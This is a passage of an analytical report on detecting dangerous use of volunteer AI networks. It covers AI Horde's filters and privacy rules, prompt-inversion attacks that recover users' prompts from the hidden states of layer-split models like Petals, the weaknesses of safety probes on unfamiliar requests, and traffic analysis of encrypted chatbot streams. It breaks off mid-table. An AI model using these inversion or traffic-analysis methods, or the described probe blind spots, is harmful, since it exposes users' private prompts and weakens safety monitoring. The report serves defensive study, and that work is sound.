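AI Horde's *Privacy Policy* (2024) says people can use the service "completely anonymously". It also says the coordinator automatically collects usage data, which may include users' IP addresses and prompts. Providing an email address is optional. For users who log in through another service, AI Horde stores their ID number from that service. Users are therefore anonymous to the volunteers, but the coordinator may hold both the prompt and the IP address it came from, which an investigator would want.

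The policy sets no fixed period for keeping this data. AI Horde generally keeps usage data for less time than other personal data, unless it needs the data for security, to improve the service or to meet a legal duty. The security exception could well cover the log of flagged prompts.

Under its policy, AI Horde may have to disclose personal data when the law requires it or when a court or government agency makes a valid request. The policy also allows the project to disclose data in good faith to investigate possible wrongdoing connected with the service or to protect someone's safety, so it could report a user without waiting for a court order.

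Nodes receive prompts that aren't linked to the user's personal information, though a prompt may itself contain some. SillyTavern's *AI Horde*, part of the manual for a popular chat client, warns users never to send names or email addresses. The standard node software doesn't show replies to the node's owner, but an owner could modify it to record both prompts and replies. Users can lower this risk, but not remove it, by restricting their requests to nodes that have been on the network for some time. Anyone who runs a bot or website that passes requests to AI Horde can also read them.

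This division protects users from curious volunteers fairly well. It also means that a volunteer who happened to notice a plan for an attack would not know who wrote it, and would have to take the job number to the people who run the coordinator. The node software's only documented report about harmful content concerns blocked images.

### How well the filters work

Db0 spent weeks of working time on the problem and came to regard the text filter alone as "inherently a losing game". People can express one idea in many ways, and image models respond to more of them than a list of patterns can cover. Each time Db0 extended the list, some users found new wording. Blocking certain requests by pattern alone would also have blocked a great many harmless ones. The image scan avoids part of this problem because it checks the generated picture, however the user worded the request.

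In Db0's own tests, the scan was fairly accurate and had very few false positives, mostly anime drawings, in which adult women tend to look very young. An early version also consistently blocked one kind of picture of adults until Db0 added another check. The library now includes an optional second model that improves results on anime. Db0 published no error rates, and no one appears to have independently measured the filters' accuracy.

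If the scan had wrongly blocked even 0.1% of the 12 million images in the monthly total above, 12,000 harmless images would have been lost in a month. One volunteer who ran a node commented under Db0's post that the filter had blocked one of their own images, out of dozens, although their prompts asked for mature adults. A single complaint can't establish an error rate, but false flags can drive away volunteers whose hardware the network depends on. This volunteer was considering leaving, and was bothered less by the lost image than by the thought of a log that put their username beside a label for child abuse material.

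Db0 said the aim was a detection rate high enough to frustrate persistent abusers until they left, and never expected the filters to catch everything. The filters can achieve this even if the same people carry on elsewhere, for example on their own computers.

### The dispute over the filter

The longest objection under Db0's post came from a commenter who claimed that generated images involve no real child and that making them freely available would protect children by destroying the market for real ones. The commenter also argued that the filter blocks drawings that are obviously not photographs, that volunteers should decide which risks to take, and that a compulsory filter on a volunteer project would encourage lawmakers to demand filters everywhere, including for copyright. They proposed a setting that would send blocked requests to nodes whose owners were willing to accept them.

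Db0 answered that volunteers do not want to make such images on their hardware and would face real risks if anyone found them there. The same danger applied to the coordinator's servers, and Db0 called it an "existential risk". Db0 added that AI Horde had almost no other filters and that, because it was free software, anyone was free to copy it and run "a completely uncensored version of it". Other commenters sided with the project and told the critic to take it up with lawmakers or generate images at home.

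Neither side offered much evidence. The critic cited statistics on abuse without naming a study, and Db0 declined to argue the point. The objection about drawings is partly supported by Db0's account, which shows that the scan blocks some harmless anime. However, the proposed setting would not have removed the risk to the coordinator, because it handles jobs for every node and a volunteer's consent covers only their own machine.

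AI Horde's rules apply only to people who use its coordinator, as the offer to run an unfiltered copy shows. But a copy starts with no volunteers. According to the glossary, each such network has its own nodes, users and kudos, and the official one was the only public instance when the project wrote the entry. Someone who left because of the filter would have to persuade strangers to lend their graphics cards for requests that AI Horde refuses.

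### What would carry over to text

The coordinator already receives every text prompt and answer, so it could filter, log and block text requests about weapons or hacking much as it does image prompts. Node owners could also keep word lists for text. But words are a less reliable sign of dangerous use in text requests than in image prompts, because fictional characters often build bombs and break into computers. AI Horde promotes its text nodes for creative writing and conversation, and in Db0's 2023 figures a single role-play model, Pygmalion 6B, handled 44.5% of text requests.

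The image scan has no close equivalent for text. It works because AI Horde forbids a combination of two properties that are both visible in the finished picture. A node could run a classifier on finished text, but an answer about computer security seldom shows what the user intends. Written sexual material about children is an exception, because the same two properties would appear in the text and a node could check for both.

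AI Horde has started to develop checks for text. Its developer kit includes *safety*, which defines a standard form for recording the verdict on a text, with entries for sexual content, child sexual abuse material, hate speech, violence and self-harm, but none for weapons, hacking or fraud. The entry for child sexual abuse material is required when checking images but optional when checking text. The form only records a verdict, and the documentation describes compulsory checks for image nodes but none for text nodes.

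Running a classifier on each node would also take up memory that the volunteer's model needs. When Db0 restored an earlier filter for sexual images, some owners had to expect crashes and reduce their machines' workload. Small classifiers would fit more easily, but the ones tested in *PreAct-Bench* missed most early signs of harmful plans.

The coordinator, which receives every request, is a better place for such a classifier. If AI Horde handled 300,000 text requests a day and the classifier matched the 0.05% false-positive rate of Anthropic's newer system, it would flag about 150 harmless requests a day, and a volunteer organisation would have to find people to read them.

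## What a node holding part of a model can learn

AI Horde's volunteers can screen requests because they receive each request as text. In a layer-split network such as Petals, where several nodes each run some of a model's layers, volunteers instead receive hidden states, which are lists of numbers. Some researchers have still recovered most of a prompt from hidden states, and others have trained small classifiers to detect harmful requests from them.

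### Why hidden states reveal the prompt

A node in the middle of the chain receives one vector for each token of the prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 100-token prompt arrives as 409,600 numbers. No single number stands for a word, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), designers typically treat these vectors as a privacy boundary because they assume nobody can turn the numbers back into text.

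*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts produce different hidden states with probability one. The full set of vectors at any one layer therefore determines the prompt exactly, and a node in the chain receives that full set. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and check which hidden states a given text produces. The last token's vector alone also determines the prompt in principle, but the paper offers no efficient way to recover it from that vector.

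The vectors also contain clear information about individual words. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) compared two sentences that were identical except that one had "dog" where the other had "cat". After the first layer, the vectors differed far more at that word than at any later one. Each vector depends on all the tokens before it, but its own token has by far the most influence.

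Petals' developers warned users about nodes that hold the model's first layers. The client takes each token's starting vector from a public table, so the owner of the first node can use the same table to recover the tokens. Newer studies examine nodes that hold later layers.

### How much researchers have recovered

In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated a chain of nodes running the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. One node's owner passed on the correct results but kept a copy of the hidden states, which nobody else in the chain would notice. When this node was the last of four, the owner recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews, each in its correct position. The best earlier method in the comparison recovered 22.8%.

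Prompts are hardest to recover at the last node, because the hidden states have already passed through 60 layers. Recovery was only slightly better at the second node, at 92.0%. Names and other key terms were harder to recover than ordinary words, because one wrong token makes the whole term wrong. At the last node, 66% of them were recovered in full.

Luo and colleagues ran Petals' software on their own machines with smaller models. They assumed that the owner knew only the parts of the model that ran on their own equipment, and they tested three levels of preparation:

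- An owner who could send unlimited queries and had sample texts similar to other users' prompts recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested.
- An owner whose sample texts were of a different kind recovered 81% to 92% in Llama-3.2, depending on the layer.
- An owner with few queries and no sample texts recovered 87% near the start of Llama-3.2 but only 13% at the end.

Later layers therefore protect users mainly from owners who have not prepared. The queries needed to prepare would have cost only about $3 for the first owner and $91 for the second, at the prices Google then charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

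Long prompts are vulnerable too. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered nearly all of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3. Some of their mistakes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", barely changed the meaning. With a model specialised in programming, they recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding benchmark exactly. But they recovered only about 4% of short prompts exactly when working from the last layer of Llama 3.

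Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, also found that depth alone offers little protection. With no defence applied, recovery fell only from 84.7% after four layers to 81.1% after 16, halfway through the model.

| Study | Model and setting | Position | Share of tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, four simulated nodes | Second, third and last node | 92.0%, 90.5% and 88.4% |
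| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, five simulated nodes | Last node | 87.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.2, owner with sample texts of a different kind | Start, middle and end | 92%, 89% and 81% |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama-3.2, owner with few queries and no sample texts | Start, middle and end | 87%, 51% and 13% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3, one prompt of 4,112 tokens | Middle layer | 86.9 out of 100 on a token-matching score |
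| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, medical texts | After 4 and 16 of 32 layers | 84.7% and 81.1% |

All these results come from laboratories or simulations, and a real volunteer may have less equipment. Qu and colleagues' method requires running the layers before the volunteer's own, and someone who joined a network because their graphics card is small may be unable to do that for a large model. Luo and colleagues' approach does not require this.

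The studies measured prompt recovery, but the answer is probably exposed too. Each new token of the answer passes through the chain so the model can produce the next one, and every node receives that token's vector.

In some networks, including SwarmLLM by default, the last node produces the answer as readable text. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, studied how well the owner of such a node could guess the prompt from the answer alone. An earlier method they tested reproduced only 4% of user prompts exactly, although its guesses were often close in meaning. Their own method increased the overlap in wording between guess and prompt by about five points out of 100 on average.

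### What defences cost

A defence has to remove information about the prompt while leaving enough for the model to answer it. Researchers often measure the damage to the answer by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Defence | Share of tokens recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each node adds random noise (Qu and colleagues) | 79.5%, down from 88.4% | Perplexity of 14.2, with severely reduced text quality |
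| Each node rounds its numbers to 4 bits (Qu and colleagues) | Significantly lower | Perplexity of 28.3 |
| The client adds noise before sending (Luo and colleagues) | 5% to 7%, down from at least 94% | The answers become nonsense |
| The nodes compute on encrypted data (Luo and colleagues) | None, because the numbers stay encrypted | About 14 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| The client compresses the hidden states (Noorbakhsh and colleagues) | 54% to 63%, down from 89% to 97% | Perplexity 1.5 to 2.7 times higher and 5.6% to 8.4% more delay |

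The last of the five defences is the most practical. The user's computer runs the model's first four layers. After each layer, a small added module compresses every vector from 4,096 numbers to 256 and expands it again, which permanently discards some information. This loss affects rare words most. From one airline review, the owner of the receiving node could still recover the airline's name and the general praise, but got the route code wrong.

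Noorbakhsh and colleagues also show that a weak defence can look strong if it is tested only against the attack used to develop it. One of the defences that adjust the hidden states without discarding anything cut recovery to about 50% against that attack, but a newly trained attack recovered over 85%.

No defence of this kind can remove all the risk. Let *x* be the prompt, *A* the hidden states that the client sends, and *y* the next token. Write *I*(*A*; *x*) for the amount of information that *A* carries about *x*. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that

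*I*(*A*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *x*)

The hidden states can't contain more information about the next token than they contain about the prompt, so if they revealed nothing about the prompt, the nodes could not continue it. Encryption avoids this limit because the nodes never hold readable numbers, but it is far too slow for conversation.

SwarmLLM has an option to keep the first and last parts of the model on the user's computer, so that the nodes in between never handle text. Given these findings, the owners of those nodes could probably still recover much of the text. Qu and colleagues told the developers of Petals and of a similar project, LocalAI, about their results 60 days before publishing them. They advise users to keep sensitive information out of prompts or to work only with people they trust.

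### How a probe scores a request

An honest operator may want to detect dangerous requests without reading anyone's prompt. A probe can do this by calculating a score directly from the hidden states. The simplest kind uses the formula

score = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is a vector of hidden states, usually the one for the prompt's last token, which contains information from all the earlier tokens. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight in the vector *w* and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

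Suppose *h* had only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights *w* were 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* were −1. Then *w*·*h* + *b* would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be 0.82. An operator who flagged everything above 0.5 would flag this request. Developers run many labelled prompts through the model and adjust *w* and *b* until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, tested a larger probe, a six-layer neural network, on Llama-3.1-8B. It has 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's own size, and takes under a millisecond to run. A volunteer's computer could easily manage that. They evaluated it on three public collections of harmful and harmless texts and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. The formula for F1 is:

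F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A probe that flagged every request would have perfect recall, but if most requests were harmless, its precision would be low, and therefore so would its F1.

F1 also depends on the share of texts in the benchmark that are harmful, which is far higher than in live traffic. The false-positive rate is more useful for predicting what would happen on a network. If half of a benchmark's texts are harmful, the rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The last two columns of the table use this assumption and apply the result to a network where 0.01% of requests are dangerous, as in the earlier worked example.

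| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated precision on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 15% | 0.05% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 13% | 0.06% |

At the BeaverTails rate, the probe would raise about 154,000 false flags per million requests while catching 81 of the 100 dangerous ones. The WildJailbreak result is much better, but Khatri and colleagues used only the part of that collection in which harmful requests are not disguised.

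### Why probes fail on unfamiliar requests

Khatri and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different texts from the same collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also tested probes on texts from other collections. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on familiar collections. But after training on harmful questions from BeaverTails, probes on seven models recognised only 12% to 43% of the harmful requests in another collection, AdvBench. After training on a different set of questions, they recognised at most 15%. They also flagged 5% to 21% of harmless instructions from an unfamiliar source.

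The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually worded. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new questions as harmless. When the model rephrased the same questions in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program).

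A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. The probes' high benchmark scores are therefore less impressive, since a probe can score well without recognising harm.

The models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether requests were harmful, the models identified at least 96% of the harmful requests in two collections. But getting an answer requires running all of a model's layers, and one node in a layer-split network has only some of them.

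### From the benchmark to a volunteer's node

The probe of Khatri and colleagues reads only the final layer, so in a chain of four nodes only the last node's owner could use it unchanged. The others would need probes trained for their own layers. Wang and colleagues tested probes on other layers. Those on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar texts, close to those on later layers, but recognised only 23% to 33% of the unfamiliar harmful requests. Probes on the middle layer recognised 32% to 46%. A node near the start of the chain could therefore run a probe that scores well in testing but misses most unfamiliar harmful requests.

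Reading several layers may help, but a volunteer's node may not hold all of them. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for attempts to get around a model's rules. It averages scores from a range of layers, such as the middle half of the model, and its best overall F1 was 0.87. Many dangerous requests would not involve such an attempt, because users of open-weight models can choose versions with few rules.

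*SALLIE* also shows how much adjustment each model needs. On a model that wasn't used to choose the detector's main settings, F1 on text was only 0.62. Azov and colleagues raised it to 0.79 by setting a new alarm threshold. A network that offers dozens of models would need someone to prepare and maintain a detector for each. The target was to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs, but even the best version of the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless texts in the final test. At that rate, a network would produce about 5,000 false flags per million harmless text requests.

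Probes work in at least one live service, the Anthropic system described by Cunningham and colleagues. But Anthropic runs the whole model and uses a larger classifier to check what the probe flags. An isolated volunteer has no second classifier and no large store of past traffic to learn from.

Published tests show that probes at both early and late layers work on texts similar to their training data but often fail on other texts. None of these tests used live traffic from a layer-split network, so performance on a volunteer's node can only be inferred. It would probably be worse than on the benchmarks because the requests would be more varied and dangerous ones much rarer.

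### What one node's refusal achieves

Even with a perfect probe, a single volunteer could do little to stop a request, because a Petals client replaces any node that stops responding and would presumably also replace one that refused.

Suppose 20 nodes serve a model divided into four parts, with five nodes holding each part. If one owner refuses a dangerous request, four others can still run that part. The request is stopped only if all five holders of the same part refuse. If ten owners chosen at random screened perfectly, the request would still go through 93.5% of the time, because the ten would include all five holders of at least one part only 6.5% of the time.

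Refusals would block more requests if few people hosted the model, or if the holders of one part agreed to refuse together. But in an open network, anyone can add another node that holds that part.

An owner could instead flag the request and keep serving it. Rerouting would then not interfere with detection, but the owner would knowingly help produce the answer. Flagging would also cover only the requests that reached that node, which might be just one piece of a harmful task.

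### The same access helps honest and dishonest operators

If a network gives operators the hidden states they need for a probe, dishonest operators will get them too. Sending the hidden states to a separate safety auditor would not solve this problem. Dong and colleagues consider an auditor who receives hidden states to check for harm and secretly stores them. Even without access to the model's parameters, this auditor could recover prompts of about 1,000 tokens with a matching score of 81.6 out of 100.

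Dishonest operators also have an easier task than honest ones. In the 20-node example, an honest owner who refuses a request doesn't stop it from being processed. If clients choose evenly among the five holders of each part, a dishonest owner receives a fifth of all requests and can try to recover the prompt from each. That owner needs no help and doesn't have to decide which prompts are dangerous.

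Better privacy could also make detection harder. The compression that Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested mostly removes rare and specific words, such as the names of drugs and diseases. A probe for biological or chemical weapons would probably depend on the same kind of words. Leaving the hidden states unprotected would preserve that signal, but if one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the other 9,999 would also be exposed.

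## What encrypted traffic reveals about AI use

A node's owner can study a request because it arrives on the owner's machine. An internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi carries the user's traffic but can't read it because it is encrypted, though the provider knows whose subscription it belongs to. They might also be able to infer what a request is about through traffic analysis, which uses the size, timing and direction of encrypted data without decrypting it.

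### Why encryption leaves a pattern

TLS encryption scrambles a message but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*

Here *C* is a small constant. Anyone along the route can also record each message's timing and direction, because the network has to deliver it.

AI services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. This reveals more than sending the answer as one long message, which would give away only its total length. If *C* were 100 bytes and every word were one token, the message carrying "is" would be 102 bytes and the one carrying "laundering" would be 110. A whole answer becomes a long series of message sizes, with gaps between messages that depend on how fast the model produced each part. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that in 2024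 researchers worked out token lengths from such series and often reconstructed the text of the answer.

### Recognising one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's account, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of a prompt from the encrypted answer. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models hosted by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each.

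The researchers recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them. They trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20, so the test wordings were new to the classifiers. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that makes no mistakes. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. These included open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, though companies were running them. Traffic from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens in each message, was harder to classify, with a score of 83.5%.

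Size mattered much more than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% using only sizes and 64% using only timing.

Few real conversations are about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic. For the same 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at recalls of 5%, 10% and 20%. At those recalls, observers would miss at least four fifths of the target conversations, but every conversation they flagged would be on the topic. For eight models, the projected precision was still 100% at a recall of 50%. Microsoft concluded that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about chosen topics. It added that the figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

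### How much zero false alarms can show

A projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. It doesn't follow that the true false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* harmless conversations all pass without a false alarm is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*nf*</sup>

If a test produces no false alarms in *n* conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms is about 5%.

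If all 11,716 Quora questions had been in the test set, the true false-alarm rate could be 3/11,716, or 0.026%. With 10,000 other conversations for each target, that rate would produce 2.6 false alarms per target. A classifier with 10% recall would catch an average of 0.1 targets for every 2.6 false alarms, so its precision could be as low as 0.1 / (0.1 + 2.6), or about 4%.

The actual test set was probably smaller. McDonald and Bar Or don't say how many Quora questions it had, and their description of the split puts every Quora question in the training and validation sets. But their results suggest it had about 2,343, a fifth of the total. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 Quora questions would produce that 10.5%, and also the 2.3% that the paper reports for several other models at 10% recall.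 Several of the weakest classifiers, which used only timing, scored 46% or 47%. Random guessing would also score about 46% on a test set of 2,343 Quora questions and the 2,000 target conversations that the paper describes.

The table gives the lowest precision compatible with a test that produced no false alarms, again with 10,000 other conversations per target.

| Harmless conversations tested | Possible false alarms per target | Lowest precision at 5% recall | At 10% recall | At 20% recall |
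|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (probable test set) | 12.8 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 11,716 (all Quora questions) | 2.6 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

These are worst cases, and the true precision could be far higher. But the results are consistent with both a classifier whose flags are all correct and one whose flags are wrong more than 99% of the time. Showing that at least half the flags would be correct at 10% recall would have required about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The projection is also somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever of three types of classifier did best for each model.

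The experiment shows that encrypted traffic carries a strong signal about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or also found that more training data improved their classifiers, so an observer with more resources might do better.

### Sorting traffic into known categories

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) tests a wider range of things that an observer might try to identify. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges between users and models by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. The prompts cover six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and what the paper calls adversarial requests. The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts and bargaining.

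The abstract gives higher accuracies than the main experiments in the body of the paper, so the table lists both.

| What the observer tries to identify | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models wrote the answer | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six categories the prompt belongs to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents is doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0%, for two ways of organising the team |

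The 67.4% figure is based only on the answers. Pouryousef and colleagues left out the users' messages because their length made the category too easy to identify. For example, a request to summarise a text is long because it contains the text. A classifier that used only the length and timing of the requests was right 52% of the time.

All these figures depend on the closed-world assumption that every exchange belongs to one of the classes in the training data. The prompt classifier has six classes, including mathematics and code, but none for "something else", so it would still assign one of the six to a request for a recipe or a bedtime story. The researchers also assumed that the observer can tell exactly where each exchange begins and ends.

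Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 92.2%, when a classifier had to choose between 20 models instead of five. Changes in how people used the models reduced accuracy more. When the researchers added standard instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. A classifier that had learned to recognise tasks from agents organised in one way was right 83% of the time for agents organised that way, but only 52% of the time for agents organised differently.

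Identifying the model could help a monitor somewhat, for example if one model were popular mainly because it had no safety training. But the monitor would learn nothing from this about any particular request.

### A topic is not a harm

Questions about a sensitive topic can have little to do with dangerous use. All 100 money-laundering questions concern the law, including "Is money laundering a crime?" and one about the duties of financial institutions. Students, journalists and bank employees have good reasons to ask them, and someone who wanted to launder money would more likely ask how to do it. McDonald and Bar Or did not test whether traffic can be used to tell these two kinds of question apart.

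In some cases it can't. Two people who send the same question for different reasons get answers with the same kind of pattern. Even a perfect topic detector would then be a poor detector of harm, because

precision for harm = precision for topic × share of conversations on that topic that are harmful

If one conversation in 100 about a dangerous pathogen were malicious, a detector that always recognised the pathogen would flag 99 innocent conversations for every malicious one. A hosting company could read the flagged conversations to find the malicious one, but an internet provider could not, because it has only the encrypted traffic.

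The adversarial requests in the benchmark come closest to a test of recognising harm. The classifiers identified 71% of them, and 66% of the requests they labelled adversarial were adversarial. Since five sixths of the data came from other categories, these figures imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary requests. At those rates, a network with 100 dangerous requests in a million would produce 71 correct flags and about 72,000 false ones, so only about 0.1% of flags would be correct. The classifiers may also have learned to spot refusals, because models often decline adversarial requests in a few stock sentences. That would not help on a network where users choose models that rarely refuse.

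An observer who could reconstruct the words could judge a conversation better. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with medical and legal AI applications. They recognised the topic about 90% of the time and recovered, on average, about 70% of the information in a conversation. They had first collected many of their own conversations with the same application to learn what its traffic looked like. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original. Reconstructions of this quality are enough to expose someone's illness, which is a serious loss of privacy. But they are weak evidence of what a person asked, because a language model wrote them and may have filled the gaps with plausible inventions.

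### What happened to similar methods on Tor

Researchers have studied a related method, website fingerprinting, for much longer. It tries to identify the page that someone is loading through Tor. Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, about 512 bytes, so an observer has only their number, direction and timing to work with. (Investigators in some criminal cases have used timing for another purpose, to link a person to activity on Tor.)

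Laboratory studies reported very high accuracy for years, but they used artificial traffic. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) surveyed 28 datasets and found that all but one earlier study used automated browsers to load a chosen list of pages. Jansen and colleagues then recorded 13.9 million connections that real people made through Tor, after scrambling the site names. The connections led to 1.1 million domains, 80% of which appeared only once. Half of the connections carried at most about 10 kilobytes, far less than an ordinary web page. Most of the traffic on the real network is therefore unlike the training data of a classifier trained on artificial traffic.

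In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso were the first to evaluate website fingerprinting on genuine Tor traffic. They concluded that it might work for a small set of websites but was probably infeasible for a larger one.

Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, dispute that conclusion. They argue that the earlier study put the observer at a disadvantage, because the observer had to learn from traffic labelled by domain instead of by page and sometimes had as few as ten examples of a site. They ran a Tor relay of the kind users connect to first and collected real users' traffic as background, without storing addresses or destinations. They then used their own computers to visit the 103 pages that the classifiers had to recognise. With ten background connections for each visit to these pages, the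 best classifier had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%.

Real background traffic alone therefore doesn't defeat the method, but other realistic changes sharply lowered its F1 scores (see table).

| Change | Classifier | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in Australia, testing in Canada | Deep Fingerprinting, which ignores timing | 0.973 | 0.939 |
| Training in Australia, testing in Canada | Robust Fingerprinting, which uses timing | 0.974 | 0.046 |
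| Six months between training and testing | Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.685 |
| Tor splits the traffic over two routes and the observer sees one | Deep Fingerprinting | 0.939 | 0.379 |

In the last case, a relay with a much faster connection than its competitors carried more of the traffic and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The results also depend on how rare the monitored pages are. Trained on plenty of background data, the best classifier had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. Its precision was 80% when there were 100 other connections for each monitored one. At the same rates, its precision would be about 4% if there were 10,000 for each monitored one, the ratio in the money-laundering projection. When a test produces fewer than ten false alarms, Shadbeh and colleagues report a cautious lower limit for precision instead of the raw figure. McDonald and Bar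 Or did not do this for their projection.

Classifiers trained on AI traffic may go out of date even faster than those trained on web traffic, because a model writes a new answer each time and companies often replace their models, whereas a web page sends much the same files on every visit until its owner changes it. The changes in wording seem to matter less than one might expect, since McDonald and Bar Or found no clear effect when they varied the setting that controls how random the answers are. They did not test how well their classifiers worked months later.

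### Traffic between volunteers' computers

All the AI traffic in these experiments came from companies' services or from servers the researchers ran. None of the earlier AI traffic studies that Pouryousef and colleagues review measured a volunteer network either, so how well traffic analysis would work on one has to be inferred from the network's design.

The results should carry over best to the Ollama servers left open to the internet. The benchmark's agents used a small open-weight model running in Ollama, and its other models were also open-weight, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, a size common on those servers.

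In AI Horde, a volunteer's machine sends its result to the coordinator, and the user's client collects it there. If the text arrives in one piece, someone watching the user's connection learns its total length and roughly how long it took, but not the length of each word. In the benchmark, classifiers identified the prompt's category 37% of the time from the answer's total volume alone, compared with 67% from all the answer's features.

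In a layer-split network such as Petals, the nodes exchange vectors that are the same size for every token. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes whether the token is "is" or "laundering". Someone watching the connection between two nodes could estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and could time each round. They could not see the lengths of the words, which *Whisper Leak* used to get its best results. The remaining data resembles the timing data on which the classifier for Mistral Large scored only 64%.

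Timing would also be less reliable than in the laboratory. Each token passes through several home connections with different delays, and some networks change the route as the load shifts. In one of Shadbeh and colleagues' tests, random delays of up to 20 milliseconds per cell reduced the recall of Robust Fingerprinting from 98% to 31%. Petals' chat website was an exception to much of this. Its server ran the client for visitors, so if it streamed answers to their browsers, their connections carried the same kind of pattern as those of a company's customers.

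PlanetServe, the network that hides who sent a prompt, splits each prompt into pieces and sends them along different routes. This limits what the people forwarding the pieces can observe, but splitting hides nothing from the user's own internet provider, which carries all the pieces. Shadbeh and colleagues make the same point about Tor's split routes.

Volunteer networks also make it harder to tell whose request the traffic carries. A household that runs a node exchanges data all day on behalf of strangers, and PlanetServe's users forward one another's messages. If an internet provider recognised a suspicious pattern on one of these connections, the subscriber might have had nothing to do with the request. With a company's chatbot, the traffic on a home connection at least comes from someone using that connection.

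A provider would first have to notice that the traffic involves AI. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for unapproved AI agents on office computers. Two rules based only on how programs behaved also flagged every program that behaved the same way with a non-AI service. Knowing which service a program connected to solved this problem. A company's AI service has a known name or address, but a volunteer's node may be hard to distinguish from millions of other home computers unless the network publishes a list of its nodes. A model that runs entirely on the user's computer produces no traffic to analyse.

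### Padding, batching and added packets

AI services can hide these patterns by adding random text to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching), or mixing in fake messages (added packets). McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, a model whose traffic was unusually hard to disguise.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
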